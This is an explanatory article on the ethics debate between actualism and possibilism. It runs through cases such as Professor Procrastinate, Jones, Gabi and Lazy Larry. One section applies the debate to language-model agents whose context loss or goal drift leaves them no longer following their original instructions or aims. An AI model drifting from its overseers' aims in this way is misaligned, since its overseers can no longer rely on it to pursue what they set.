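# Actualism and possibilism about an agent's own future unreliability

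## What is the choice facing an agent that expects to botch a task?

Actualism and possibilism are rival views in ethics about whether an agent's own future failings bear on what it ought to do now. They disagree when someone could do a job well, would in fact do it badly, and would do better to turn it down than to botch it. Actualists judge an option by what the agent would do after taking it. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action it could carry out over time, even if it wouldn't carry it out. The dispute grew out of work on utilitarianism and the logic of obligation in the 1960s and 1970s, and most participants are consequentialists, who rate acts by the value of their results. But the problem arises for any moral theory on which there is at least some reason to bring about good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's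 *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019).

"Actualism" and "possibilism" also name a dispute in metaphysics that has no bearing on the ethical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate*, possibilists in metaphysics believe that reality includes merely possible people and things, which are not actual but could have been. Actualists deny this.

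### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. In Baker's version, in *Knowing Yourself—And Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, the professor is invited to review a friend's new book. The friend thinks clearly but writes murkily, so the professor's review would bring out contributions that other reviewers would miss. Friendship and professional duty both seem to favour accepting. But the professor knows that if he accepts, he will never write the review, and no review at all is the worst result. Zimmerman (1996), in *Actualism and possibilism*, gives the same predicament to a reviewer named Rick and adds that if Rick refused, the invitation would go to someone less qualified who would get the job done.

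Some numbers make the choice easier to follow.

| Course of action | What happens to the book | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | It gets an excellent review | 10 |
| Decline | A less able reviewer covers it | 6 |
| Accept and never write | It gets no review | 0 |

Actualists say the professor ought to decline, because declining would lead to an outcome worth 6 and accepting to one worth 0. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the course of action worth 10, which he is able to carry out.

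The values are illustrative, and only their order matters for these two verdicts. The distances between them matter once failure is a question of chance, and they may also affect people's intuitions about the case. Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, argue that a case invites the actualist answer when finishing is only slightly better than declining and botching is far worse, and the possibilist answer when finishing is far better and botching only slightly worse. With values of 10, 6 and 0, the professor would gain 4 by finishing rather than declining and lose 6 by botching, so this case doesn't strongly invite either answer.

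Holly Goldman, who now publishes as Holly M. Smith, introduced the case in 1978, and philosophers have been retelling it ever since. In some versions, a graduate student's paper needs comments before a job talk. *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* (Cohen and Timmerman) uses a jealous guest who would get drunk at an ex-partner's wedding, and *Actualism and possibilism* (Timmerman and Cohen) uses a woman who would be unkind about a friend's mediocre concert. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) still uses the professor, as the familiar example of someone who predicts that he won't do what he has strong reason to do.

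### What he could do and what he would do

Actualists and possibilists can agree about how much willpower the professor has, that he is able to accept, and that, having accepted, he is able to write the review. Baker describes him as suffering from "a vice, not a compulsion". The two sides disagree about whether finishing the review, which he could do but wouldn't, counts as an option that bears on whether he should accept.

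The summary of the debate on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, says that a person "could" do something later if there is a schedule of intentions, open to that person from now on, that would result in the act if followed. In its example, a man named Gifre has a bag of cookies. It would be best for him to eat one and put the bag away, second best to eat none, and worst to eat them all and make himself sick. He could eat just one, because if he decided to stop after the first cookie, he would stop. But he will find the first cookie delicious and decide to carry on, even if he resolves now to eat only one.

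That last detail is an extra stipulation, which Baker leaves open in telling the professor's story. A firm enough resolution today might get the review written, or nothing he intends today might make any difference next month. Securitists, a later school, think that what he ought to do depends on which of these is true, because an agent ought to do what belongs to the best course of action it can ensure through its present intentions. Hybridists, later still, give the professor two moral "oughts", one possibilist and one that takes his expected failings into account.

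### Would-facts and courses of action

"If the professor accepted, he would not write the review" states a would-fact, a truth about what an agent would freely do in a given situation. Philosophers call these truths counterfactuals of freedom, and the actualist's argument depends on them.

A would-fact doesn't imply that the agent must fail. In Baker's example, a tennis player who has just lost would punch his opponent if he went over to shake hands, even though he could shake hands peacefully. Would-facts also depend on how fully one describes the situation. It may be true both that the professor would not write if he accepted and that he would write if he accepted and the editor telephoned every Monday. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of the ethical debate treats only would-facts with fully described circumstances as relevant to what an agent ought to do, given all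 the facts.

The problem arises because the professor has some power over whether it is true that he would accept and not write the review. If he accepted and then wrote it, that claim would be false. Nearly everyone in the debate assumes that agents have this power, as Cohen and Timmerman remark in their chapter on consequentialism. The professor can only plan around a forecast of rain, but he could prove a forecast of his own idleness wrong by sitting down to work. Baker asks whether an agent's own will is part of the situation the agent faces, or whether the professor is cheating when he treats as given something he could change. Actualists can reply that the review will be just as unwritten whatever the source of the failure. Possibilists can reply that a person who could simply do the work isn't entitled to plead that he won't.

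Most participants in the debate assume, often just for convenience, that there is a fact about what the professor would do, and not merely about what he might do. *Probabilists* reject this assumption because they think a free choice requires an open future, in which there are only probabilities of his writing or not writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia holds that the debate can arise without the assumption. That seems right, at least for practical purposes, since an agent that thinks it will very probably botch a task still has to decide whether to take it on.

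A course of action is a set of acts performed over time, called an act-set in the literature. Accepting belongs to two of the professor's courses: accepting and writing, worth 10, and accepting and not writing, worth 0. Actualists evaluate accepting by the course that would follow, and since he would not write, they give it 0. Possibilists rank whole courses, each running to the last act the agent can perform, and require every act in the best one. They don't score accepting separately, and they hold that the professor ought to accept because he ought to accept and write.

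### Ought he, given the facts, or given what he knows?

"Ought" has more than one reading, and the difference matters for an agent that merely expects to fail. What philosophers usually call objective obligation depends on all the relevant facts, including those the agent doesn't know, while subjective obligation depends on what the agent believes or what its evidence supports.

Suppose the professor has missed every deadline for ten years but, though he can't know it, this book would grip him and he would finish the review in a week. Given the facts, even an actualist should tell him to accept, since accepting would lead to 10. But given only his evidence, an actualist should tell him to decline, since everything he knows about himself suggests that accepting would lead to 0.

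Most of the literature discusses obligation relative to the facts, but the same disagreement arises about obligation relative to the agent's evidence. Baker stipulates that the professor knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly about it, so he ought to do the same thing on both readings. This simplifies the example, but real agents have only evidence about themselves, such as a record of past jobs or a habit they have noticed. Zimmerman, a possibilist, later defended something close to the evidence-relative reading. According to a review of his book *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he rejects both the objective and the subjective views in favour of the Prospective View, on which an agent ought to choose the option that is, morally speaking, most reasonable for it to choose. So a possibilist can allow for ignorance about the world and still refuse to let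 the professor's laziness count in his favour.

### How the debate arose

The problem came out of an attempt to show that utilitarianism contradicts itself. Hector-Neri Castañeda made the attempt in a short article of 1968, using two principles. One comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation: if an agent ought to do both A and B, then it ought to do A and it ought to do B. In symbols, with O for "the agent ought to",

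O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B).

The other principle, which he took to be basic to every form of utilitarianism, is that an agent ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any available alternative.

Suppose that doing both A and B is the best option. In Fred Westphal's example, a teacher would help his class most on a warm day by opening the window and shutting the door. By the utilitarian principle he ought to do both, so by the principle from logic he ought to open the window and he ought to shut the door. But the utilitarian principle, applied to each act separately, then requires each to be better than every alternative, including the other act, which is impossible.

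Lars Bergström replied that opening the window and shutting the door are not alternatives, because the teacher can do both. Dag Prawitz and Westphal instead tied each act to the time it is performed, so that A is supposed to be the best thing to do at the first moment and B the best at the second. They also proposed the view, named possibilism some years later, that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to the best course of action open to the agent.

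In 1972, Harold Zellner answered with a case in which attaching times doesn't help. It would be best for a teacher named Tom to commute to campus and teach his classes, and second best for him to lend his car to two people so that they can go on a date. But if he commuted, he would skip class, which would be worst. As in the professor's case, these outcomes can be valued at 10, 6 and 0. Tom ought to commute and teach, since that is worth 10, so by the principle from logic he ought to commute. But commuting, taken as an act at the first moment, would lead to 0, while lending the car would lead to 6, so by the utilitarian principle it is false that he ought to commute. The same contradiction results, and Bergström's reply doesn't resolve it, because Tom can't both drive his car to campus and lend it out.

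Zellner himself concluded that the utilitarian principle had to be abandoned. His case moved the argument away from a technicality about windows and doors. Its second contradiction depends on the fact that Tom would skip class, so a philosopher who wants to avoid the contradiction has to decide how much that fact matters. Possibilists accept that Tom ought to commute and stop evaluating the commute by what would follow it. Actualists continue to evaluate it that way. Some of them deny that Tom ought to both commute and teach, while others accept that he ought to do both but deny that he therefore ought to commute.

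### Agents that forget or change

People are no longer the only agents with reason to doubt their later conduct. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to carry out a task over many steps by issuing commands and reading the results. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and language-model agents have some degree of it. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. When the text of a long task outgrows the window, the surrounding software may cut the oldest text, replace it with a summary or start a fresh session. The agent can then no longer use some earlier information, which is called context loss. An agent may also undergo behavioural drift, a change over time in what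 it pursues or how it acts that its overseers did not decide to make. A change in what it pursues is usually called goal drift. Because of context loss or drift, the system that finishes a task may lack the original instructions or no longer follow the original aims. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to the common presumption that such agents can sustain coherent goals at all. The debate between actualism and possibilism fits these agents imperfectly, because its standard cases are about people and most of the argument has been about vices, such as the professor's. An agent that has lost its instructions fails through something more like ignorance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also lists among the things that can make a would-fact true.

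## Why might the agent be required to decline?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, actualism in its simplest form is the view that, at a time t, an agent ought to do an act at a time t′ if and only if

- the agent can do it at t′, and
- what would happen if the agent did it is better than what would happen if the agent did anything else at t′.

For the professor, declining (6) is therefore better than accepting (0). Accepting and writing the review would be worth 10, but this outcome doesn't count in the comparison because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he would write it, actualists would tell him to accept.

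The definition mentions two times because an agent can have an obligation in advance and then lose the ability to fulfil it. *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (Goldman 1976) describes a teacher who has promised to hand out a list of paper topics in Wednesday's class but arrives without one. By then she can't hand it out, so if "ought" implies "can", she is no longer obligated to. The obligation she violated is the one she had on Tuesday night, when she still had time to write the list.

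### Jones and the faculty meeting

The simple definition gives a clear answer about the professor's first step. But once it also covers later acts, it can require combinations of acts that nobody could perform. Goldman illustrated this kind of conflict with the case of Jones, a faculty member deciding whether to go to her office or stay at home.

At the office, Jones could attend a faculty meeting and cast the deciding vote for a language requirement that the college ought to adopt. But nobody has told her that the requirement is on the agenda, so she would assume the meeting was routine, skip it and talk to a student instead. She would wrongly suspect him of faking psychological problems to get out of her course and would therefore discourage him from seeking psychiatric help, and he would eventually have a breakdown. At home she would prepare her lectures and write up her notes. Jones would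 fail because she lacks information, not because of a vice like the professor's.

Goldman gives no numbers for this case, but the professor's will do.

| First act | Best that Jones could do next | What she would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the office | Attend the meeting and vote for the requirement (10) | Talk to the student and discourage him (0) |
| Stay at home | Prepare lectures and write up notes (6) | Prepare lectures and write up notes (6) |

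This morning, going to the office would lead to an outcome worth 0 and staying at home to one worth 6, so Jones ought to stay at home. As of this morning, there are also eight things she could be doing at the time of the vote later in the day, including voting either way, advising the student either way and hanging out the laundry. Voting for the requirement would have the best results of the eight, so it is also true this morning that she ought to vote for it, which she can't do if she stays at home.

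Goldman also considers a narrower principle, which compares each later act only with the alternatives Jones would have at that point. On this principle, Jones ought to attend the meeting, because that would lead to better results than talking to the student, and she ought to prepare her lectures, because that would lead to better results than washing the laundry. But she can't do both, since they would happen at the same time in different places.

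### Goldman's repair

Both versions apply to each stage of the day separately, so their instructions for different stages may conflict. Goldman's repaired principle starts with the first act and works forward.

1. Take the acts that the agent can do right now. For each, ask what sequence of acts would in fact follow it. The agent ought to do the act with the best sequence.
2. Suppose that the agent did this act, and take the acts that would then be immediately available. Of these, the agent ought to do the one that would lead to the best sequence.
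3. Repeat the second step for each later stage.

Jones ought to stay at home, since 6 is better than 0. At home, preparing lectures would lead to a better sequence than doing the laundry, and after that, writing up her notes would be better than fixing lunch. So she ought to stay at home, prepare her lectures and write up her notes, and she can do all of these. As of this morning, it would be wrong for her to attend the meeting, because she could get there only by first acting wrongly. If she went to the office anyway, she would then be obligated to attend, since that would lead to something better than talking to the student.

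One advantage Goldman claims for her principle is that it preserves the attractive idea that if an agent ought to do something, it ought to do whatever is necessary for doing it. The case of Smith, who is able to rob Brown and then return the money, seems to be a counterexample to this idea. Surely Smith ought to return the money, but he can't return it unless he robs Brown first, so it seems to follow that he ought to rob Brown. On Goldman's principle, Smith has no obligation to return the money until he has taken it, and by then he has already committed the robbery, so the obligation can't require him to commit it. Similarly, before the professor answers the invitation, he has no obligation to write the review. Many possibilists find this intolerable, and it is one reason they charge that actualism excuses vice.

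Some readers have found it incoherent that the principle treats the same act in two ways. When we decide whether Jones ought to stay at home, we take it as fixed that she would then prepare her lectures, but when we decide whether she ought to prepare them, we treat this as one of several things she is free to do. Goldman answers with an example of two drivers, Green and White, who are about to collide. White is going to swerve right. In working out Green's obligation we take that swerve as given, but in working out White's own obligation we treat it as one option among several. The example shows that the procedure is coherent, but it does not settle whether an agent may plan around its own later choices as a driver plans around someone else's, which possibilists deny.

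The repair also depends on what counts as a single act. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is one long act that begins now. It would lead to 10, so the first step of the principle would require it. But the same step forbids accepting, which is the first part of that act. According to a principle of deontic logic, an agent that ought to do both A and B ought to do A. The agent would then be both required to accept and forbidden to accept, so the contradiction returns. Goldman acknowledges the problem in a footnote. One solution would be to give up the deontic principle, which she is very sceptical about anyway. She prefers to sort acts by "size" and apply her own principle only to acts of a certain size, but she left the details for another occasion.

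Jordan Howard Sobel, who arrived at actualism independently in *Utilitarianism and past and future mistakes* (1976), defined what an agent ought to do in a way that accounts for the size of acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, a life is one of the complete courses of action that possibilists rank, and a minimal act is one that the agent can't stop once it has begun. An agent can secure a life if it can immediately perform a minimal act and the whole of that life would follow if it did. Sobel holds that an agent ought to perform an act if and only if the act belongs to the best life the agent can secure when the act begins, and no incompatible act by the same agent also meets this condition.

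Writing a review takes many separate efforts, and the professor could abandon it at any point, so accepting and writing isn't a minimal act. He could act now in ways that would lead to his declining, worth 6, or to his accepting and not writing, worth 0, but nothing he could do now would lead to the life worth 10. So he ought to decline, and Jones ought to stay at home for the same reason. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter later instead kept both conflicting verdicts about such cases by relating each to a different set of options.

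None of this allows an agent to treat a failure as fixed when the agent could prevent it now. Goldman considers a teacher who would watch television if she took her students' papers home to grade, but only because she has already decided not to grade them. It would be absurd to tell her to leave the papers at work for that reason. Goldman answers that decisions are presumably voluntary and have effects, so a complete theory should judge them as well as acts. If deciding now to grade the papers would get them graded, she ought to decide to grade them, take them home and do it. Richard Chappell, who defends actualism in *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), similarly says that if a man's future bad behaviour depends on his giving in to it now, he ought to stop giving in now.

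### The worst outcome

Goldman's principle and possibilism require the same acts of an agent who would never do wrong later, but they differ about agents who would. In Goldman's terms, possibilists value an act for the later acts it would *enable* the agent to perform, while actualists value it for the later acts it would *lead* the agent to perform.

The best-known argument for actualism is that an agent who does what possibilists require may bring about the worst result available. Goldman imagines considering whether to volunteer to run her department's placement service. If she worked hard, she would find respectable jobs for all the graduate students. But she is lazy and would neglect the work, so most of them would find nothing. If she doesn't volunteer, someone competent and hardworking will take the post. Possibilists have to say she ought to volunteer. Goldman thinks anyone who knew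 the facts would tell her not to. She also sees little point in requiring an act that gives someone the chance to do great things if that person would use it to do something disastrous.

The objection is harder to dismiss when more is at stake. Suppose that failing to write the review is worth −1,000 instead of 0. Possibilism still implies that the professor ought to accept, because accepting and writing is still the best available course. In a version of the wedding case from Cohen and Timmerman, the guest would drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians if she attended, whatever she decided beforehand. Possibilists still hold that she ought to accept the invitation.

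Possibilists can fairly point out that the pedestrians would die because she disobeyed the other part of the instruction, to stay sober. Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman also distinguish unconditional from conditional obligations. The professor's unconditional obligation is to accept and write. A conditional obligation tells an agent what to do given some further fact. Given that he won't write, the professor ought to decline. So possibilists can agree with actualists that declining is better than accepting and not writing.

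How much this helps depends on whether the conditional obligation ever turns into an unconditional one. Write O(B/A) for "given A, the agent ought to do B". Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, discuss two rules for getting from the conditional form to the unconditional one:

- factual detachment: from A and O(B/A), infer O(B);
- deontic detachment: from O(A) and O(B/A), infer O(B).

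Factual detachment implies that the professor ought to decline, because he won't write, and given that he won't write, he ought to decline. Deontic detachment implies that he ought to accept, because he ought to write, and given that he writes, he ought to accept. Loewer and Belzer point out that no consistent extension of standard deontic logic can contain both rules.

Possibilists therefore have to reject factual detachment, at least while the agent could still make the condition false. They have a reason to reject it, since an unrestricted rule would let anyone acquire a duty to do the second-best thing merely by being about to refuse the best. But the professor knows that he won't write. He has a conditional instruction to decline, whose condition he knows to be true, and an unconditional instruction to accept, and possibilists say that he ought to follow the unconditional one. Distinguishing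 the two instructions keeps their view consistent and explains why accepting and then failing is worse than declining, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about the unconditional instruction. Cohen and Timmerman similarly think that conditional obligations make possibilism more palatable without removing its tension with the consequentialist idea that agents should always act in ways that would bring about the best outcome.

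### What a friend would advise

Suppose the professor asks a friend who knows him well whether to accept. The friend should surely tell him to decline, and actualists infer that he ought to decline. In a similar example from Goldman, a politically radical friend is offered a job at a university whose social climate would turn him into a conservative elitist, and you advise him to refuse it. Goldman argues that if you were offered the job and were just as susceptible, it would be irresponsible to ignore your susceptibility.

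Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that giving advice is itself an act, and that advisers ought to do the best *they* can, even if that means saying something false. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. The child ought to turn right because hundreds of lives depend on it, so we should tell him to turn left. The friend can get the professor to decline but not to write, so the best the friend can do is say "you ought to decline", whether or not that is true.

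Feldman has shown that "we should advise him to do it" doesn't entail "he ought to do it". But his example, a child who does the opposite of what he's told, is a poor model for the professor. We tell the child to turn left because we want him to turn right, whereas the professor's friend wants the professor to follow the advice. Chappell drops advice and asks what a benevolent onlooker who knew the professor's flaws would want him to do. She would be exasperated to see him accept, and unlike what we tell the child, her exasperation isn't a trick to influence him.

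A possibilist can reply that the onlooker would be happier still if the professor accepted and wrote the review, so her preferences don't favour declining over everything he could do. An adviser can also honestly say, consistently with possibilism, "You ought to take it on and write it, but if you're not going to write it, say no." A friend who simply says "decline" may be giving only the second half of this advice. So the advice argument establishes less than the actualist wants. It relies largely on the thought that an adviser should treat the professor's failure as settled, and it gives no separate reason for the professor to do so.

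### The ticket and the flight

In 2009, Christopher Woodard argued from a case in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith is a little afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, second best to do neither, and worst to buy the ticket and not board. If she bought the ticket, she could board but wouldn't. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this fact has no bearing on whether she should buy the ticket. If it matters here, it should matter in moral cases too, unless prudence and morality differ sharply in this respect.

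Smith's fear of flying complicates the example. If it made boarding impossible, possibilists would also tell her to save her money, and Woodard's verdict may appeal to readers partly because they imagine her that way. A case Goldman used in 1976 avoids this problem. A doctor recommends a diaphragm over the Pill on medical grounds. The patient could use the diaphragm every time, but she knows that she is impulsive and sometimes won't bother. It is important to her not to become pregnant, so she chooses the Pill. Goldman finds this perfectly rational, and it is hard to disagree.

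Zimmerman denies that possibilists have to treat prudence and morality differently. In his view, an agent's control is what matters. Suppose Smith's friend Fred would be deeply disappointed at not seeing her if she failed to board. Her reasons would now be partly moral, but she would have the same control over whether she bought the ticket and boarded. So Zimmerman says that in both cases she ought to buy the ticket and board, and therefore she ought to buy the ticket.

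Zimmerman's reply answers the charge of asymmetry, but only by accepting the verdict about prudence that Woodard found hard to believe. On that verdict, Smith ought, for her own good, to pay for a seat that she will leave empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a possible drawback of the reply, but adds that intuitions about prudential cases are at least mixed in the literature on rational choice.

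Some philosophers also challenge the appeal to control. Goldman argues that we have no more direct control over our own future acts than over other people's. Smith can decide today to board next week, but she may change her mind before then, just as a friend may break a promise. Chappell objects that possibilists confuse what an agent can control at some time or other with what it can control at the moment of decision. Smith will control whether she boards when she reaches the gate, but she has to decide today whether to buy the ticket. Zimmerman can still insist that both acts are hers and that nothing prevents her from performing them. This supports holding her responsible if she doesn't board, but it gives her little reason to buy a ticket she knows she won't use.

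## Why might the agent be required to accept and finish?

Possibilists can agree that if the professor accepted, his friend would end up with no review. They blame the professor for this but still think he ought to accept, because he is able to write the review and nothing else he could do would be better. They argue that if his unwillingness to write is a fault, it can't release him from the duty.

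The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines possibilism in nearly the same form as actualism. At a time t, an agent ought to do an act at a time t′ if and only if

- the agent can do it at t′, and
- the act is part of the best course of action that the agent can perform from t′ until the last time it can act.

The second condition doesn't mention what the agent would do.

Possibilists hold that an agent can perform a course of action if it can do the first act, would then be able to do the second, and so on to the end. The professor can accept and would then be able to write, so he can accept and write even if nothing he does today would guarantee the review. Actualists agree that he can do this, according to *Probabilism*, but many deny that a course can be obligatory unless the agent can secure it.

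### Feldman's definition

Fred Feldman, whose reply to the advice argument appeared above, defines obligation in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. A world is accessible to an agent at a time if the agent could still bring it about. In Feldman's definition, an agent ought, as of t, to see to it that p if and only if

- p is true in some world w that is accessible to the agent at t, and
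- no accessible world in which p is false is as good as w or better.

The professor has three accessible worlds. He accepts and writes in the first (value 10), declines in the second (value 6), and accepts but doesn't write in the third (value 0). He ought to accept, because he does so in the first world, and the only world in which he declines is worse. He has no obligation to decline, because he declines only in the second world, and the first is better. The third world doesn't affect either result, even though it is the one that would come about if he accepted.

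The words "as good as" allow for ties. If a long review and a short one would both be worth 10, the professor ought to write a review, but he may choose the length. The reference to a time works as it does in actualism. Once he has declined, he no longer has a duty to write, but declining was wrong when he did it.

### From a duty to do both to a duty to do each

Castañeda used the principle of deontic logic that "ought" distributes over "and". The principle is plausible because an agent can't do two things without doing each of them.

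Feldman's definition guarantees this result. Suppose that an agent ought to do both A and B.

1. There is then an accessible world w in which it does both, and every accessible world in which it doesn't do both is worse than w.
2. The agent does A in w.
3. Any world in which it doesn't do A is a world in which it doesn't do both, and is therefore worse than w.
4. So the agent ought to do A. The same reasoning shows that it ought to do B.

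The same proof supports the more general principle of normative inheritance: if doing one thing logically entails doing another, an agent obligated to do the first is also obligated to do the second. Cohen and Timmerman call an inherited obligation, such as the professor's obligation to accept, *dependent*.

Actualists evaluate accepting separately from accepting and writing, so an actualist who thinks that the professor ought to accept and write has to give up distribution. Jackson and Pargetter do give it up, and they accept that he ought to accept and write and that he ought to decline, even though he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their answer to this problem, which is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, which he can do, he would have had no duty to decline, and he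 would leave none of his duties unfulfilled.

Jackson and Pargetter's answer shows that the professor can avoid doing wrong. But he still has to answer the invitation, and it's strange to tell him that he ought to accept and write but ought not to accept. Their view also has an odd result when we compare an act only with not doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who could go to work, gamble at home or, worst of all, kill someone at home. If he didn't gamble, he would kill. Gambling is therefore better than not gambling, so on this comparison he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. Jackson and Pargetter can add that he ought to go to work when all three options are compared, but someone deciding what to do then has to work out which comparison matters.

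In *Portmore on Possibilism*, Richard Chappell avoids the conflict by denying that obligations apply to sequences of acts. At each moment there is one thing the agent ought to do, and the professor ought now to decline. Douglas Portmore, whose draft chapter Chappell was criticising, replies with the case of a patient who needs either of two drugs but would die if given both. The doctor may give either drug, but giving both would be wrong, and Portmore thinks a moral theory should allow us to say so. Chappell answers that once the doctor has given one drug, giving the other is itself a wrong act. This settles what the doctor should do at each step, but people also judge plans before anyone starts on them, and Chappell has to explain those judgements in some other way.

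### Escaping a duty by being likely to shirk it

Imagine that the professor has a diligent colleague who receives the same invitation. They are equally able to write the review, but only she would write it. According to actualism, she ought to accept and spend a week on the book, while he ought to decline and has the week to himself. The only difference between them is his laziness. Possibilists hold that they have the same duty and object that actualism rewards the professor for his vice.

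Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, describe a case with higher stakes. Gabi has $500 and plans to buy a games console tomorrow. If she still has the money then, she will be able to save three innocent lives with it just by deciding to. But she would buy the console instead, whatever she intends today. Knowing this, and wanting to avoid doing wrong, she buys the console today.

Actualists have to say that it would be wrong for Gabi to buy the console tomorrow, because she could then save three people by deciding to. They also have to say that she may buy it today, because keeping the money wouldn't save anyone. So Gabi can avoid wrongdoing by buying the console a day early, even though the same three people die either way.

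Actualists can still use the worst-outcome argument, and add that if Gabi could rid herself of her selfishness today without great sacrifice, she ought to do so. Chappell also points out that on *any* moral theory, people can reduce their later duties by acting wrongly now, because "ought" implies "can". For example, once Gabi has spent the $500, even possibilists don't think she ought to donate it.

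Chappell's point is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Possibilists say Gabi loses her duty to donate by doing something wrong, spending the money, whereas actualists say she loses it without doing anything wrong. Goldman saw a similar difficulty in the case of the teacher who arrives without her list of paper topics. She thought the teacher surely couldn't "be let off the hook so easily", so she looked for a duty the teacher had earlier, on Tuesday night. Gabi has no comparable earlier duty, unless she had one when she made the choices that made her selfish.

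### The murderer who could kill no one

Actualism can also require acts that seem plainly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia imagines a mass murderer with two occasions to kill.

| Now | Later | Deaths | When it would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill no one | Kill no one | 0 | Never, though he could do it |
| Kill one person | Kill no one | 1 | If he killed now |
| Kill no one | Kill ten people | 10 | If he didn't kill now |

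According to possibilism, he ought to kill no one on either occasion, since that is the best course he can perform, and so he ought to kill no one now. Actualists compare what would follow each of his present acts. One person would die if he killed now, and ten would die if he didn't, so they say he ought to kill someone now, even though nobody is threatening him and he could avoid killing anyone. Jackson and Pargetter can at least add that killing now violates another obligation, to kill no one on either occasion. Goldman's and Sobel's principles don't allow this addition.

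Chappell's reply, *Portmore on Possibilism*, concerns a milder case of Portmore's, in which Angry Tony will beat his son later unless he lets off steam by slapping a woman named Valerie. Portmore thinks it absurd that Tony ought to slap Valerie when he could refrain from hitting anyone. Chappell denies that Tony can now choose to refrain from hitting anyone. For now, he can only choose whether to slap Valerie. If he doesn't slap her, he will later face another choice, and actualists agree that he ought then to leave his son alone. But if he would in fact beat his son, slapping Valerie is the less harmful choice now.

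Portmore also asks how slapping Valerie could be what Tony ought to do if he would surely owe her restitution afterwards, which suggests that he violated a duty to her. Chappell changes the case so that Tony would be *compelled* to beat his son later. Even possibilists would then tell him to slap Valerie, and he would still owe her restitution. So someone can owe restitution for doing what he ought to do, perhaps because a weightier consideration overrode a real duty. This seems to answer the point about restitution, but it doesn't show that Tony should treat his own future violence as he would a compulsion, and possibilists can fairly say that this is what they dispute.

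The murderer case may also prove less than it seems to. Many people believe that it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to stop *somebody else* from killing ten. Anyone who believes this will find the actualist verdict appalling, whatever they think about future failings. An actualist who isn't a consequentialist could also accept a ban on killing and so reject the verdict. Gabi's case is a better test because buying a games console is not wrong in itself.

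Portmore also objects that actualism condemns innocent acts. A woman buys a car, and ten years later she drives while sleepy and has a fatal accident. She wouldn't have had the accident if she hadn't bought the car, so actualism seems to imply that buying it was wrong, even though she could have bought it and stopped driving when she became tired. Chappell replies that she had no reason to expect the accident, so buying the car wasn't wrong relative to her evidence. This reply works for obligations that depend on evidence, but an actualist about objective obligation still has to condemn the purchase. If she had known ten years earlier what she would do, calling the purchase a mistake would sound much less strange.

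### Apathetic Andy

Timmerman and Swenson (2019) point out in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* that possibilism also lets people off the hook. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their argument with Apathetic Andy, who has spare income he could give to charity tomorrow. He can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that well-off people ought to give much more to the poor. Andy finds philosophy tedious. If he read Singer, he would donate tomorrow. If he played games, he would spend the money on more games, although he would still be able to donate.

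Playing and then donating ties for best with reading and then donating. Feldman's definition therefore gives Andy a duty to donate, which he does in both cases, but no duty to read, which he does in only one. So he may play video games tonight. Possibilists still hold that he ought to donate tomorrow, but they don't require him to read tonight, which is the only thing that would get him to donate. Actualists do require him to read, because he would donate if he read and wouldn't if he played.

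Timmerman and Swenson's own version, about Lazy Larry, breaks the tie. Larry believes that he will have a chance tomorrow to save three lives by donating $500, but that he will do so only if he reads Singer tonight. He also knows that playing video games would give his opponents a tiny bit of extra joy. The best he can do is play tonight and donate tomorrow, so possibilism *requires* him to play.

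A possibilist can reply that Larry won't escape blame, since he will violate his duty to donate tomorrow. But suppose Larry is wrong about himself, and tomorrow he finds the willpower to donate. He then fulfills that duty, yet he spent the evening playing video games while believing that three people would die because of it. Timmerman and Swenson think he is clearly to blame for this, even though he did what possibilism required of him given his beliefs. They also cite a related point from Goldman, writing as Holly Smith in 2014, that possibilism has trouble explaining why people ought to gather information before they act. If someone could do the right thing later without investigating, possibilism may not require her to investigate, even if she would in fact do the wrong thing.

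Possibilists could blame Larry for playing, even though he ought to play, because he expected it to lead to something much worse. If they would also blame him for reading Singer instead, he can't avoid blame, perhaps through no fault of his own. If they wouldn't, he is to blame for doing what he ought to do but not for doing what he ought not to do. Timmerman and Swenson think blaming him either way is the less bad option. A possibilist might defend blaming him only for playing by saying that Larry has a conditional obligation to read, given that he won't donate otherwise. That would explain why nobody should blame him for reading, but it would also concede that the sensible instruction for Larry tonight takes his weakness into account.

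### Blaming the agent who declines

Suppose the professor declines because he knows he wouldn't write, and he sincerely wants to spare his friend. Actualists say he does what he ought to, so it is hard to see how they could blame him. Timmerman and Swenson trace the difficulty to the plausible principle that people are blameless for an act if it is permissible given what they know and they do it for the right reasons and not for any wrong ones. In one of their cases, Tammy tortures a cat for five minutes because she knows she would otherwise torture it for ten, although she could leave it alone. If she hated doing it and did it only to reduce the cat's suffering, actualists might even have to praise her.

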